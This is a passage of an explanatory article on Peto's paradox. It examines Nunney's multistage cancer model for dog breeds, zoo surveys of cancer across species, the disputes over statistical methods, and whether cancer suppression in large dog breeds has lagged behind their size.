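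Nunney tried values of M from 2 to 6, separately and in some combinations. For the 85 breeds with figures from at least two of the three national collections, the best fit was M = 4 with A = 7.84 × 10⁻⁷. The curve gives these results for a small, a large and a giant breed:

| Weight | Expected lifespan | Calculation | Cancer share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 12.9 years | 7.84 × 10⁻⁷ × 5 × 12.9⁴ | 11% |
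| 35 kg | 10.5 years | 7.84 × 10⁻⁷ × 35 × 10.5⁴ | 33% |
| 70 kg | 7.7 years | 7.84 × 10⁻⁷ × 70 × 7.7⁴ | 19% |

The 35 kg breed has seven times as many cells as the 5 kg breed, but its shorter life cuts the resulting risk by 56%, so its cancer share is about three times as high. The 70 kg breed has twice as many cells as the 35 kg breed, but it lives 2.8 years less, which cuts the risk by 71%, so its cancer share is lower.

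The peak is at the weight where these two effects balance. The slope of W × (13.3 − 0.08W)^4 is

(13.3 − 0.08W)^3 × (13.3 − 0.40W)

which is zero when W = 13.3/(5 × 0.08), or about 33 kg. At that weight, an extra kilogram adds 3% to the number of cells and takes 3% off T^4. Most of the breeds with the highest recorded cancer shares are close to this weight.

In the model, giant breeds have a lower cancer share only because they die so young. If a 70 kg dog lived for 12.9 years, like a 5 kg dog, the full formula would give it a cancer share of about 78%, while the approximation would give an impossible 152%. The approximation also overestimates smaller shares, giving 33% where the full formula with the same constants gives 28%. Using the full formula throughout would flatten the curve somewhat but leave the peak at the same weight.

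### Why the fit does not prove that M is four

Because T depends only on W, the curve is a function of weight alone. A determines its height, and M determines the weight at which it peaks, which is 13.3/((M + 1) × 0.08). Nunney also mentions a line that fits the average lifespans in the Finnish data, T = 10.0 − 0.07W. Using it would move the peak for every value of M.

| Driver mutations (M) | Peak with Nunney's lifespans | Peak with Finnish lifespans |
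|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 kg | 48 kg |
| 3 | 42 kg | 36 kg |
| 4 | 33 kg | 29 kg |
| 5 | 28 kg | 24 kg |
| 6 | 24 kg | 20 kg |

The estimate of M therefore depends heavily on the weight at which the cancer share stops rising and on the line used for lifespan. Anything else that lowers the share in giant breeds will also change the estimate. For example, early euthanasia of giant dogs would move the peak to a lower weight and make M look higher than it is.

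The best-fitting number of mutations also differs slightly between datasets. Four fitted best in the American and British data, five did marginally better in the Finnish data, and three did marginally better for the 36 breeds in all three collections. The fitted curves also differ in height, with a cancer share at 35 kg of 38% in the American fit and 27% in the Finnish fit. The American figure may be higher because the records came from teaching hospitals.

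Related breeds are not fully independent evidence, so Nunney repeated the analysis using the average for each of 16 groups of related breeds. M = 4 again fitted best, with almost the same A. This makes it unlikely that one large family of breeds produced the result, but it does not address the problems with lifespans and causes of death.

The data also do not firmly establish that the share falls in giant breeds, since only three of the 85 breeds weighed more than 60 kg. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* fits a different curve to the Finnish figures for modern breeds, and this curve keeps rising with weight. That curve gives 17% at 10 kg and 29% at 50 kg, compared with 19% and 29% on Nunney's curve for the 85 breeds. The two curves differ greatly only among giant breeds. At 70 kg, the rising curve would reach about 32%.

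#### Is four a plausible number?

Nunney argues that four is about what one would expect in dogs if human cancers need about five mutations. People weigh roughly twice as much as wolves and have a reproductive life five times as long, so they should need slightly more protection. He assumed that evolution had reduced cancer during the breeding years to the same level in both species:

2 × (50uk)^5 = (10uk)^4

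where 50 and 10 are the reproductive lives in years, and 2 is the ratio of cell numbers. The solution is uk = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. If each driver mutation has a one in a million chance of occurring per division, the cells divide 16 times a year, or once every 23 days, which is realistic for human stem cells.

He calls this a "hand waving" argument, and it is a weak check. With a mutation chance of one in 100,000, the same equation gives fewer than two divisions a year. His value of uk also predicts far too little cancer. Even if all of the very roughly 20 trillion cells in a 35 kg dog could start a cancer, the formula with four mutations gives a risk of only 1–2% over 10.5 years. Growing clones and the many possible combinations of driver mutations could make up the difference, but then the simple formula would no longer describe how the cancers arise.

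### How much of the variation the curve explains

Across the 85 breeds, the correlation between the curve and the recorded cancer shares is 0.61, so the curve explains 37% (0.61²) of the variation between breeds. In the separate datasets, the correlation ranges from 0.43 in Britain to 0.66 in the United States.

Some of the remaining variation comes from small samples and wrong diagnoses, which no theory could predict. But one country's figures usually predict another's better than the curve does, so breeds seem to have lasting differences in cancer that their weight does not explain.

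Comparing dogs of the same age is a better test of cell number, because it does not depend on the lifespan line. With T fixed, cancer risk in the formula is proportional to weight, so a 36 kg dog should have 3.6 times the risk of a 10 kg dog. In the survey of living dogs by Nam and colleagues, the larger dog was only about twice as likely to have had a tumour. The survey left out dead dogs, which may hide some of the effect of size, but large dogs also age faster, which should have exaggerated it. On this evidence, cancer risk rises with weight, but less steeply than the number of cells does.

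The curve of cancer risk against weight also does not distinguish the effect of extra cells from that of stronger growth signals. Variants in the gene for IGF-1 help make large breeds large, so a Great Dane may have both more cells than a terrier and cells that receive stronger signals to divide. If stronger signals raised the risk in large breeds, some form of protection would have to offset that increase for total risk to rise in proportion to weight or less.

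### Does a slower metabolism protect large dogs?

Larger animals use less energy per kilogram, and *A metabolic perspective of Peto's paradox and cancer* (Dang, 2015) proposes that this helps protect them from cancer. By-products of metabolism, such as reactive oxygen species, can damage DNA, so cells that use energy more slowly might collect fewer mutations. They might also divide less often.

In his 2020 paper, Nunney added this idea to the multistage model. Across mammal species, energy use per kilogram falls with about the −0.3 power of body weight, so doubling the weight lowers it by 19%. If mutations accumulate in proportion to energy use, uk falls at the same rate. For animals with the same lifespan, cancer risk is then proportional to

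C × (C^−0.3)^M = C^(1 − 0.3M)

Under the full metabolic effect, risk would still rise with size for cancers that need two mutations (M = 2), hardly change for those that need three, and fall for those that need four. Most human cancers seem to need more than two, so tall people should have about the same cancer risk as short people, or a lower one. Their risk is actually higher, so Nunney rejects the full metabolic effect.

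The effect of size on metabolism is weaker within dogs. In his 2024 study, Nunney gives the power as −0.16 across breeds, so doubling the weight lowers energy use per kilogram by about 10%. If M is 4, risk at a given age would rise with weight to the power 0.36. A 35 kg breed would have twice the risk of a 5 kg breed at the same age, but its shorter life would more than cancel this, so its cancer share would be about 10% instead of 33%. The death records clearly don't fit this, and Nunney concludes that slower metabolism gives large dogs no visible protection.

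The comparison at equal ages is less clear. A 36 kg dog should have 1.6 times the cancer risk of a 10 kg dog if the full metabolic effect in dogs applies, and 3.6 times the risk if only cell number matters. The survey's figure of about 2 is closer to the metabolic prediction. Death records may exaggerate the rise in risk with weight and the survey may understate it, so some protection is still possible in dogs.

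The human data are harder to reconcile with a metabolic effect. An effect half as strong as the one across species would reduce the predicted ratio for women from 1.13 to about 1.05 per 10 cm of height, well below the observed 1.12. Nunney accepts that a smaller effect is possible. A larger one is also possible if faster cell division in tall people offsets it.

### Breeds that do not fit the curve

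Differences between a breed's recorded cancer share and the curve can show what else affects cancer. Of the 85 breeds, only the flat-coated retriever was further above its expected share than chance would probably explain. Terriers as a group were also above their expected share, and Nunney suspects the cause was inbreeding or selection when the first terriers were bred.

All eight pointer and setter breeds had less cancer than expected, by an average of 16%, although the result was not consistent across the three countries. Bulldogs and Dalmatians also had less cancer than expected in all three, but not by enough to rule out chance.

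No breed had strikingly little cancer for its size, and Nunney takes this as evidence that breeding has not changed cancer suppression in dogs. This evidence is weak, because pointers and setters had a low cancer risk for their size as a group, yet no single breed among them stood out. A breed whose suppression had improved enough to prevent one in six cancer deaths would probably have gone unnoticed.

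#### Inbreeding

Nunney tested whether inbreeding raises cancer rates by comparing each breed's excess cancer with four genome-wide measures of inbreeding. Across the three national datasets, none of the 12 correlations was statistically significant, and 11 were slightly negative. A lack of variety in a group of immune genes also made no consistent difference, and the four breeds with the most excess cancer were only moderately more inbred than average.

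Inbreeding does seem to shorten dogs' lives, though. On three of the four measures, more inbred breeds died younger than their weight predicted, and each of these measures explained 5.5% to 11% of the variation. The fourth mainly detects recent inbreeding, so much of the harm may date from before the modern breeds existed. Nunney also cites a study in which mixed-breed dogs lived about 1.2 years longer than purebred dogs of similar size.

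These shorter lives could conceal an effect of inbreeding on cancer risk. If inbred dogs have a higher cancer risk at each age but fewer of them reach old age, their cancer share may stay the same or even fall. A comparison of inbred and outbred dogs of the same breed and age would avoid this problem.

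## What comparisons between species show

The cohort studies suggest that a person with twice as many cells as another would have roughly twice the risk of cancer. Between species, doubling body size makes far less difference, and some studies find none. Almost all the evidence comes from zoos and aquariums, where vets usually perform a necropsy (an animal autopsy) when an animal dies. Some studies count every tumour, including harmless ones, while others count only malignant tumours (cancers) or only the cancers that contributed to a death.

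### Surveys of zoo animals

According to Lynch, an early survey published in 2015 by a team led by Lisa Abegglen covered 832 necropsies from 36 mammal species and found no correlation between cancer deaths and either body size or lifespan. The team also studied 644 elephant deaths. In a reply to critics, available from Retraction Watch (2016), the team estimated an elephant's lifetime risk of dying of cancer at 4.8%.

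Lynch objects that the survey's statistics treated every species as separate evidence. If four related species have little cancer because their common ancestor had little, they amount to one observation. Later studies account for this by including an evolutionary tree in their calculations. *Lifetime cancer prevalence and life history traits in mammals* did so for 29 species and still found no link between cancer and size or lifespan, although species with larger litters had more cancer.

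*Cancer risk across mammals* is the largest study of deaths, with records of 110,148 adult zoo mammals from 191 species, including pathology reports for 11,840 of the animals. The share of deaths due to cancer ranged from zero in 47 species to 57% in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial. Body size explained less than 1% of this variation. Among species with the same life expectancy, the estimated share fell from 3.8% at 1 kg to 2.9% at about 1,000 kg, a decrease that could be due to chance. Doubling life expectancy raised the share by about a quarter, which could also be due to chance, whereas the multistage model with four driver mutations predicts a 16-fold increase. Diet seemed to matter more than size, since mammals that eat other mammals had the most cancer.

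Compton, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*, collected 16,049 necropsies from 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. With each tenfold increase in body mass, the proportion of animals with any tumour rose by 2.1 percentage points. The proportion with a malignant tumour rose by only 0.65 points, an increase that could be due to chance. In the final version, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), the link between mass and malignancy appears only after adjustment for pregnancy length. Species with long pregnancies had less cancer, and large species tend to have long pregnancies, so pregnancy length can hide an effect of size.

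### The study that rejected the paradox

Butler and colleagues reanalysed 263 of these species: 31 amphibians, 79 birds, 90 mammals and 63 reptiles. They modelled the number of malignant tumours, with the number of necropsies as one of the predictors, whereas earlier studies had mostly converted each species' records into a percentage. They found more cancer in larger species in all four groups.

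In birds and mammals, malignancy rose with the 0.126 power of body mass (95% interval 0.029 to 0.221), so doubling the mass raised it by about 9% (2% to 17%). Body length stood in for mass in reptiles and amphibians because few weights were available. Doubling the length raised malignancy by 32%. An animal twice as long has about eight times the volume, so this is almost the same effect as in birds and mammals.

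Butler and colleagues left out 11 species with extreme results, including the budgerigar and the ferret, but putting them back made little difference. Adding lifespan to the model did not remove the effect of size either.

The table compares this result with those for people and dogs. The figure for people is extrapolated from the effect of 10 cm of height to the effect of doubling cell number, using Nunney's estimates of how cell number changes with height. The other rows are based on the assumption that cell number is proportional to weight.

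| Comparison | Change in cancer when the number of cells doubles |
|---|---|
| People of the same age | Roughly 100% more |
| Dogs of the same age, between 10 and 36 kg | About 45% more tumours of any kind |
| Bird and mammal species | 9% more malignant tumours |
| Zoo mammal species, deaths from cancer | 3% fewer, possibly by chance |

These studies measured different things, but the gap between the results within people and those across species is far too wide to be explained by that. The gap is smaller for dogs.

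### How much protection a small increase implies

Butler and colleagues tested the strong form of Peto's paradox, which is that cancer does not increase with body size across species. The weak form is that cancer does increase with size, but far less than the number of cells predicts. Lynch concludes that Butler and colleagues' results contradict only the strong form.

Simons (2025), in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*, reads the size of the increase from one of Butler's graphs. Malignancy rises from about 2.5% to about 7% while body mass rises roughly 3,000-fold. Suppose that the large animal has 3,000 times as many cells as the small one, and that each cell is equally likely to start a cancer. The small animal has a 97.5% chance of avoiding cancer, so the large animal's chance would be 0.975^3,000, which is practically zero. For only 7% of large animals to get cancer, the risk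 per cell must be lower by a factor of

3,000 × ln(0.975) / ln(0.93) ≈ 1,000

At the ends of the slope's 95% interval, this factor is about 500 or 2,400. So even the steepest increase in that interval implies much stronger cancer suppression in large species.

Longer lives make the difference even larger. Lynch compares elephants with their small relatives, rock hyraxes, because about 4.5% of each species get cancer. An elephant weighs about 1,300 times as much as a hyrax. If risk rises with the sixth power of lifespan, the elephant's longer life should multiply its risk by about 1,000. Together, size and lifespan should make an elephant's risk about 1.4 million times a hyrax's. Lynch gives 13 million, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

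A thousandfold reduction in risk per cell may not require a dramatic change in biology. If a cell needs four driver mutations to become cancerous, making each one 5.6 times less likely would be enough, because 5.6^4 is about 1,000. Requiring a fifth mutation would also be enough if the cell had a 1 in 1,000 chance of acquiring it during the animal's life.

Some evidence suggests that mutation rates matter. Among the nine species for which Compton and colleagues had measurements, those that mutated faster tended to have more tumours. But slower mutation probably isn't the whole explanation. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* cites research in which the number of mutations per cell varied only threefold across mammals, while their body mass varied 40,000-fold. Even if the largest species had the fewest mutations, a threefold difference would cut each cell's risk of starting a cancer that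 needs four mutations by a factor of only 81. Large species must also need more mutations for a cancer to start, or be better at removing dangerous cells.

### The dispute over statistics

Butler and colleagues argue that cancer percentages are unsuitable for the usual evolutionary-tree methods. These methods often assume that a trait changes by small random steps, so related species differ more the longer they have been separate. But a species' recorded cancer percentage also depends on how many animals vets examined, which is not an evolved trait.

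Jack da Silva rejects this argument in *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*. He expects cancer mortality to evolve like any other trait that affects survival and reproduction, because it reflects a balance between the risk that comes with size and the resources an animal devotes to suppressing cancer. When he applied a standard tree method to the logarithm of cancer's share of deaths in dog breeds, the errors were distributed as the method assumes.

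Da Silva is right that the underlying risk can evolve, but a recorded percentage is only an estimate of that risk. Two cancers in 20 necropsies give a prevalence of 10%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. If the true figure were 5%, more than a third of samples of 20 animals would contain no cancer. Many of the zoo species have only 20 to 40 necropsies, so a good method has to account for this uncertainty.

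Compton, Boddy and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*, call Butler's method "deeply flawed". They say it makes size add or subtract a fixed number of cancers, regardless of how many animals vets examined. This seems mistaken. Butler's model uses the logarithm of the expected number of cancers, so adding a term multiplies that number. It also lets species differ in their underlying risk through the evolutionary tree. A more reasonable objection is that the model does not require the expected number of cancers to double when the number of necropsies doubles, so differences in sampling could still distort the effect of size.

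Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, avoid both problems by treating each necropsy as a yes-or-no result. They reanalysed the main datasets separately. Malignancy rose with body mass in Compton's mammals and in amphibians, but not clearly in birds or reptiles. In the data from *Cancer risk across mammals*, cancer deaths became slightly less common as mass increased.

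To test how much the results depended on sampling, Dujon and colleagues shuffled the numbers of necropsies among the species 50 times while keeping each species' percentage the same. The increase in Compton's mammals remained significant in 42 of the 50 trials. The decrease in cancer deaths remained significant in 45 trials with one measure of mortality and 30 with the other. For birds, the same test gave a significant increase in only 8 trials with one dataset and 12 with another.

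The opposite results for tumours and deaths may both be real. A tumour may have to grow larger to kill a large animal, so large animals with cancer may be more likely to die of something else. Zoos may also give their large animals better care.

Dujon and colleagues consider the paradox unresolved, partly because nobody has reliable figures for cell numbers, cell divisions and driver mutations across many species. That is a fair judgement of the strong form, because even the direction of the effect depends on the data. The weak form is much more secure, and even Dujon and colleagues expect that better data will very likely show less cancer in large species than their cell numbers predict.

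### What zoo records can miss

Zoo animals differ from wild ones in diet, exercise, infections and medical care. Some of these differences could cause cancers that are rare in the wild. For example, zoos give some carnivores hormonal contraceptives, which may raise their cancer risk. But *Cancer risk across mammals* found no difference in risk between male and female carnivores, so contraceptives, which are given mainly to females, are unlikely to explain carnivores' high cancer rates.

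Animals often live longer in zoos, which could also inflate cancer rates. But Compton and colleagues found that, except among amphibians, most of the animals with tumours had died before reaching the average lifespan for their species. The records also lacked information on cancer-causing viruses, and a necropsy can miss blood cancers, according to *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrate Species Decreases With Gestation Time*, a press release from the American Association for Cancer Research.

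Estimates for a single species can also vary widely. In their 2025 letter, Compton and colleagues cite figures for malignancy in Asian elephants ranging from 0.4% to 14.6%. Butler and colleagues found less cancer in Asian elephants than expected for their size, but the rate was not exceptionally low. A single species, even one as large as the elephant, is therefore a poor basis for a general claim.

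Biases of this size could easily create or hide a 9% increase per doubling of mass, so they matter a great deal for the strong form of the paradox. But they are too small to hide the increase expected from cell number, which would give cancer to nearly every large animal that lived long enough.

### Lineages that changed size quickly

Butler and colleagues also asked whether how quickly a species' ancestors changed size affects its cancer risk today. They used an evolutionary tree whose branches are longer where size changed faster than expected, and added up the branches leading to each species. Among birds and mammals of the same present size, species with twice the total had 43% fewer malignant tumours (14% to 64%). They attribute a 56% reduction in the Asian elephant's expected malignancy to its history of rapid size change, compared with 12% for the long-haired fruit bat, which is more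 than 30,000 times smaller. They found no clear effect in reptiles or amphibians.

A follow-up study, *Divergent evolutionary dynamics of benign and malignant tumors* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025), found the link with rapid change for malignant tumours but not for benign ones. This is the expected result if natural selection acted against the tumours most likely to kill. However, the follow-up used the same collection of zoo records, so it does not independently confirm the first result.

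In their 2025 letter, Compton and colleagues point out that the measure doesn't account for the direction of change. Species whose ancestors shrank quickly get high totals, as do those whose ancestors grew quickly, but the species that shrank may have inherited strong cancer suppression from their larger ancestors. In 2026 they reanalysed the data with their own method and found no significant link between the speed of size change and malignancy in either birds or mammals. Their method handles small samples less well than Butler's, so it may have missed a real effect.

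The link is therefore uncertain. Even if it were real, it would not rule out a temporary lag in suppression, because the tree adds up changes over millions of years, while most modern European dog breeds are less than 200 years old.

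## The argument that suppression had too little time to evolve

Two hundred years is only about 50 generations of dogs. If breeders made some dogs much larger in that time, those dogs' cancer suppression may still suit a smaller animal. This is the adaptive lag hypothesis, and it fits well with the idea that whales and elephants evolved better suppression over millions of years. Lag is a less certain explanation for cancer in large dogs, because many are no heavier than a wolf and their cancers mostly appear after the usual breeding age.

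### How the argument developed

The argument came from research on bone cancer. *Cancer selection* (Leroi, Koufopanou and Burt, 2003) cited the high rate of osteosarcoma in large dogs as evidence that larger bodies get more cancer. *Peto's Paradox* (Caulin and Maley, 2011) put the rate at 200 times that in small and medium breeds, and added that there had "probably not been enough time" for large dogs to evolve extra protection against the effects of such extreme selection for size.

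In *The real war on cancer*, Nunney also expected, on balance, that large breeds had had too little time to evolve better suppression, though he did not estimate how much time they would need. He was hesitant because dogs that die young of cancer do not breed, so natural selection could already have improved suppression. By 2024, he was emphasising a different reason, that breeders choose dogs when they are young and do not select against cancer.

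Da Silva disagrees with that explanation and defends the lag hypothesis in *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*. He points out that selection for extreme size in some modern breeds began well after the breeds were established, so those breeds may have had much less than 200 years to adapt.

### How suppression could keep up with size

The lag hypothesis assumes that suppression would catch up eventually. Nunney's evolutionary model, which he first published in 1999, describes how this could happen:

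1. A species evolves a larger body, so its tissues have more cells in which a cancer could start.
2. More animals die of cancer before they have finished breeding, and they leave fewer offspring.
3. Animals that inherit a variant preventing some of these deaths leave more offspring than the others, so the variant spreads.
4. Fewer animals die of cancer, which reduces the advantage of any further protection. Suppression stops improving when the remaining loss of offspring is too small for selection to act on.

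A very large increase in body size would create intense selection for better cancer suppression. Caulin and Maley started with a model in which people have a 2.5% risk of bowel cancer by age 90, then increased the number of colon cells 1,000 times to represent a blue whale. More than half of the whales would have developed bowel cancer by age 50, and all of them by 80. A species with that much cancer would probably die out unless its suppression improved.

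Rodents provide some evidence for the third step. The enzyme telomerase rebuilds the ends of chromosomes, which otherwise shorten as cells divide until the cells can no longer divide. Researchers who compared 15 rodent species found high telomerase activity in the tissues of all the small ones and almost none in the two largest, capybaras and beavers. Nunney notes that capybaras and beavers are only distantly related, so each must have evolved this low activity separately. The comparison supports the idea that larger animals evolve extra suppression, but it does not show how quickly that suppression evolves.

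#### When selection becomes too weak

Chance also affects which variants spread. In a small population, a useful variant can disappear because its few carriers happen to have no offspring. Effective population size, or Ne, is the size of an idealised population in which chance would change gene frequencies as fast as it does in the real one. Nunney uses a rule, dating back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, that selection becomes effective when a variant's advantage exceeds roughly 1/(2Ne).

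Da Silva takes 100 as the effective population size of a dog breed, so the threshold is 1/200. Cancer would have to reduce the breed's offspring by at least 0.5% before selection could do much about it. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, the threshold would be 0.005%. The breed could therefore retain a loss 100 times as large as the bigger population could, even with unlimited time to evolve. Nunney applies the threshold to each type of cancer separately, so a breed could keep several cancers that each fall just below it.

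The model also allows high cancer rates in old age. Cancer that kills animals after they finish breeding barely affects how many offspring they leave, so selection against it is weak. Cancer in an 11-year-old retriever is therefore not evidence that the evolution of cancer suppression has lagged behind the breed's increase in size.

Suppression may also have drawbacks. Da Silva cites experiments in which mice with extra activity of *TP53*, a major tumour suppressor gene, resisted cancer better but grew more slowly, had shorter lives and were less fertile. If such drawbacks are common, selection will favour less than the strongest possible suppression. Thomas, Giraudeau and colleagues (2020), in *Rare and unique adaptations to cancer in domesticated species*, suggest that domestic animals could tolerate these drawbacks more easily than wild ones because people protect them from predators and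 hunger.

### Why more time would not remove the effect of height

A lag in the evolution of suppression cannot explain why tall people get more cancer than short people in the same population. Nunney points out that tall and short people share a gene pool, so a new variant that improves suppression will pass to the descendants of both.

Suppose that 10 in 100 shorter people and 11.4 in 100 people who are 10 cm taller get cancer over some period. If a variant that halves the risk then spreads to everyone, the figures fall to 5 and 5.7, but the taller people still have 14% more cancer. More time for variants like this to spread would not change the relative effect of height.

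Nunney allows two exceptions. First, if geography divided the gene pool, people in one region could become taller and also evolve better suppression. A comparison across regions might then show little connection between height and cancer. Second, a genetic variant could make people taller and also protect them from cancer. He considers this unlikely because the best-known variant that affects both traits has the opposite effect on height. It causes Laron syndrome, and people with the syndrome are very short and seem to get very little cancer.

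Dog breeds resemble the geographical exception, although kennel clubs separate them by pedigree instead of distance. A variant that arises in Great Danes will not normally reach terriers, so the two breeds could in principle evolve different levels of suppression. Time could therefore matter for differences between breeds, but within a breed, a heavy Rottweiler should still have a higher risk than a light one, however long suppression has had to evolve.

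Cancer risk rises with body size much less across species than among individuals of the same species, but the trend may not reverse, since Butler and colleagues found a small increase in cancer with size across species. Caulin and Maley therefore go slightly too far in describing the contrast as an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups is the opposite of the trend between them.

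### How much larger than wolves are large dogs?

Cancer suppression can lag behind body size only in breeds that have become larger than their ancestors, so the ancestors' weight matters. People domesticated dogs from grey wolves about 15,000 years ago, according to Thomas and colleagues. Nunney puts the ancestral weight at about 35 kg. He later wrote that wolves weigh roughly half as much as people, which gives a similar figure.

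A 77 kg mastiff weighs 2.2 times as much as a 35 kg wolf, while a 2.1 kg Chihuahua weighs one-seventeenth as much. Breeders have therefore shrunk dogs far more than they have enlarged them, and only breeds above about 35 kg are consistent with a recent increase in size.

The cancer share of deaths rises with weight mainly among breeds smaller than wolves, and on Nunney's curve it peaks at 33 kg. This is hard to reconcile with the lag hypothesis. A 33 kg retriever has no more cells than a wolf, so its cancer suppression cannot have fallen behind an increase in cell number. It may get more cancer than a wild wolf simply because vets and owners keep it alive longer.

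Small breeds probably have little cancer because they inherited suppression that evolved in a much larger animal. Nunney calculates that a 5 kg breed living 13.5 years should have 26% of the lifetime cancer risk of a 35 kg breed living 11 years if cancer needs three driver mutations, or 40% if it needs five. Over many generations, a species that had shrunk this much would probably lose some of its surplus protection, either because the protection reduced fitness in other ways or because harmful mutations accumulated by chance. Nunney thinks small breeds are too young for this to have had much effect.

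Large breeds need only modestly better cancer suppression to make up for their extra cells. For a cancer that needs four driver mutations, a mastiff could offset having 2.2 times as many cells if each mutation became 18% less likely, because 0.82⁴ is about 1/2.2. But Nunney expects suppression to improve in steps, for example when an existing suppressor gene becomes active in another tissue. Doubling the number of cells may not cause enough extra deaths for selection to favour a whole new step.

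The wolf is also only a rough starting point, because breeders made the giant breeds from other dogs, which may have been smaller or larger than 35 kg. If a breed's ancestors stayed small for thousands of years, they could have lost some of the wolf's cancer suppression before breeders made them large again. The relevant increase in size would then be greater than a comparison with wolves suggests.

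### Does cancer affect which dogs breed?

Even a much larger breed will not evolve better cancer suppression unless cancer reduces the number of puppies its dogs leave. Nunney doubts that it has much effect, citing the Scottish deerhound. Osteosarcoma causes about 15–20% of deerhound deaths, but 80% of cases are diagnosed after the age of seven, so only 3 or 4 deerhounds in 100 would develop it earlier. Much of the risk is inherited, so breeders could probably reduce it if they tried. The disease's persistence suggests that they have not selected strongly against it.

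Da Silva replies that cancer is already common at breeding age. In the American hospital records, cancer's share of deaths rises from 12% at age two to 34% at age six, which is 83% of the peak reached at age ten. He adds that an early death prevents more offspring than a late one, because a young dog has more of its breeding life ahead of it. Both points are correct, but few dogs die at six, so 34% of deaths at that age is still a small number of dogs.

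#### Da Silva's calculation

Da Silva measured the strength of selection with a life table, which lists the chance of surviving to each age and the average number of offspring at that age. Multiplying the two figures at each age and adding up the results gives the expected lifetime number of offspring. He counted only ages two to six, when breeders usually breed their dogs.

A female of a giant breed (over 45 kg) would have 36.81 puppies on average, and a female of a large breed (25–45 kg) would have 39.65. He then imagined a variant that gave giant dogs the survival and litter sizes of large ones, so that its carriers would have 2.84 more puppies. Dividing 2.84 by 36.81 gives a selection coefficient of 0.08, about 15 times the threshold of 0.005.

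These totals assume that females have at least one litter every year from two to six. Most breeders surely produce far fewer than 37 puppies from one dog. But if every female had half as many litters at each age, both totals would halve and the coefficient would stay the same. Other assumptions affect the coefficient more, as the table shows. The first row is da Silva's result, and the others come from changing one or more assumptions in his life table.

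| Assumptions | Extra puppies per female | Selection coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and litter sizes of large breeds | 2.84 | 0.077 |
| Survival of large breeds, litter sizes of giant breeds | 1.85 | 0.050 |
| Survival and litter sizes of large breeds, no breeding after age four | −0.48 | −0.019 |
| No cancer deaths between ages two and six, litter sizes of giant breeds | 0.33 | 0.009 |

About a third of the original advantage comes from litter size. Da Silva treats smaller litters as a drawback of better suppression, and large breeds do have slightly fewer puppies than giant breeds at ages two to four. But giant breeds' litters shrink quickly after that. By age six, giant breeds produce 6.3 puppies a year and large breeds 7.8. Over the five years, the imaginary variant therefore increases the number of puppies per surviving female, although nothing suggests that preventing cancer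 would do this.

The result also depends on the last two years of breeding. If breeders stopped breeding dogs after age four, the variant would be a disadvantage, because very few giant dogs would have died by then and the smaller early litters would outweigh the better survival.

The most important problem is that the variant gives giant dogs the overall survival of large dogs, so it removes their extra deaths from heart disease, stomach disorders and everything else, as well as from cancer. In the life table, about 13 in 100 giant dogs die between their second and sixth birthdays. If cancer causes 12% of deaths at age two and 28% at age five, in line with the trend in the American records, it kills only about 3 of those 13. Preventing all three deaths would give a coefficient of 0.009.

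This estimate may be too low, because the American percentages are averages for many breeds and giant breeds may get more cancer when young. If cancer caused 41% of deaths at every age, the coefficient would be 0.018. Both estimates are above the threshold, so da Silva is probably right that selection could favour better suppression in giant breeds. But they are for a variant that prevents every cancer. A variant that prevented a quarter of cancers would have a coefficient of 0.002 to 0.005, which is too small for selection to act on reliably in a population of that effective size.

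#### Breeders' choices

The life table assumes that a dog that lives longer will have more puppies. But breeders largely decide how many puppies a pedigree dog has. Many healthy dogs never breed, while a champion male can father hundreds of puppies before he is old enough for cancer to be likely. Differences in looks, temperament and show results could easily affect the number of puppies more than a 1% difference in survival.

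Breeders can also select against diseases that natural selection would miss. If a breeder avoids breeding dogs whose parents or grandparents had osteosarcoma, even cancers that appear at age nine affect which dogs have offspring. This selection could be much stronger than the life table suggests, but only if breeders know about the cancers and are willing to give up other qualities to avoid them.

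Thomas and colleagues leave both explanations open. Cancer defences may evolve more slowly than size, or breeders may have prioritised size without choosing the large dogs that resisted cancer best. Breeders may also have spread harmful variants that lie close to favoured ones on a chromosome, which would have weakened a breed's cancer suppression.

In other domestic animals, the age at which a cancer appears seems to affect how strongly selection acts against it. Libechov minipigs develop an inherited skin cancer, but in 96% of them the tumours disappear completely by about six months after birth. Thomas and colleagues suggest that domestication may have favoured strong defences against the disease, or inherited mutations that cause milder forms of it. Either is plausible for a cancer that appears before breeding age. Ovarian cancer, by contrast, affects about 30–35% of hens older than three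 and a half years. Egg producers usually replace their hens by the age of two, so they have little reason to select against it.

### How long a response would take

The time that suppression needs to catch up depends on how much advantage a protective variant gives and how common it is at the start. Suppose that each copy of a variant gives its carrier 8% more offspring. The ratio of protective copies to other copies of the gene then grows by a factor of 1.08 in each generation. If 1 copy in 200 is protective, the ratio starts at 1 to 199 and has to reach 1 to 1 for half of all copies to be protective. The number of generations is

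ln(199) / ln(1.08) ≈ 69

The table gives results for two advantages and two starting frequencies. It assumes four years per generation, close to the average age of mothers in da Silva's life table, and ignores chance.

| Extra offspring per copy | From 1 copy in 200 to half | From 1 copy in 10 to half |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69 generations, about 280 years | 29 generations, about 110 years |
| 1% | 532 generations, about 2,100 years | 221 generations, about 880 years |

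With da Silva's coefficient of 8%, a rare variant would still be spreading after 200 years. It would make up about 19% of copies of the gene after 50 generations, so the breed would have only part of its benefit. But a variant that was already fairly common when the breed began would have passed 50% after little more than a century. Strong selection therefore makes an eventual response more likely but a long delay harder to explain.

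With an advantage of 1%, which is closer to the estimate based on cancer deaths alone, a rare variant would have risen from 0.5% of copies to only about 0.8% in 200 years. Suppression would then have had too little time to evolve, but mainly because selection was weak. Nunney and da Silva therefore disagree partly about emphasis, since weak selection and a short history both lead to little change.

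Chance makes the delay longer, because a useful new variant usually disappears while only a few dogs carry it. In an idealised population of 100 dogs, a new variant with an 8% advantage per copy has only about a 15% chance of spreading to the whole population, and one with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance.

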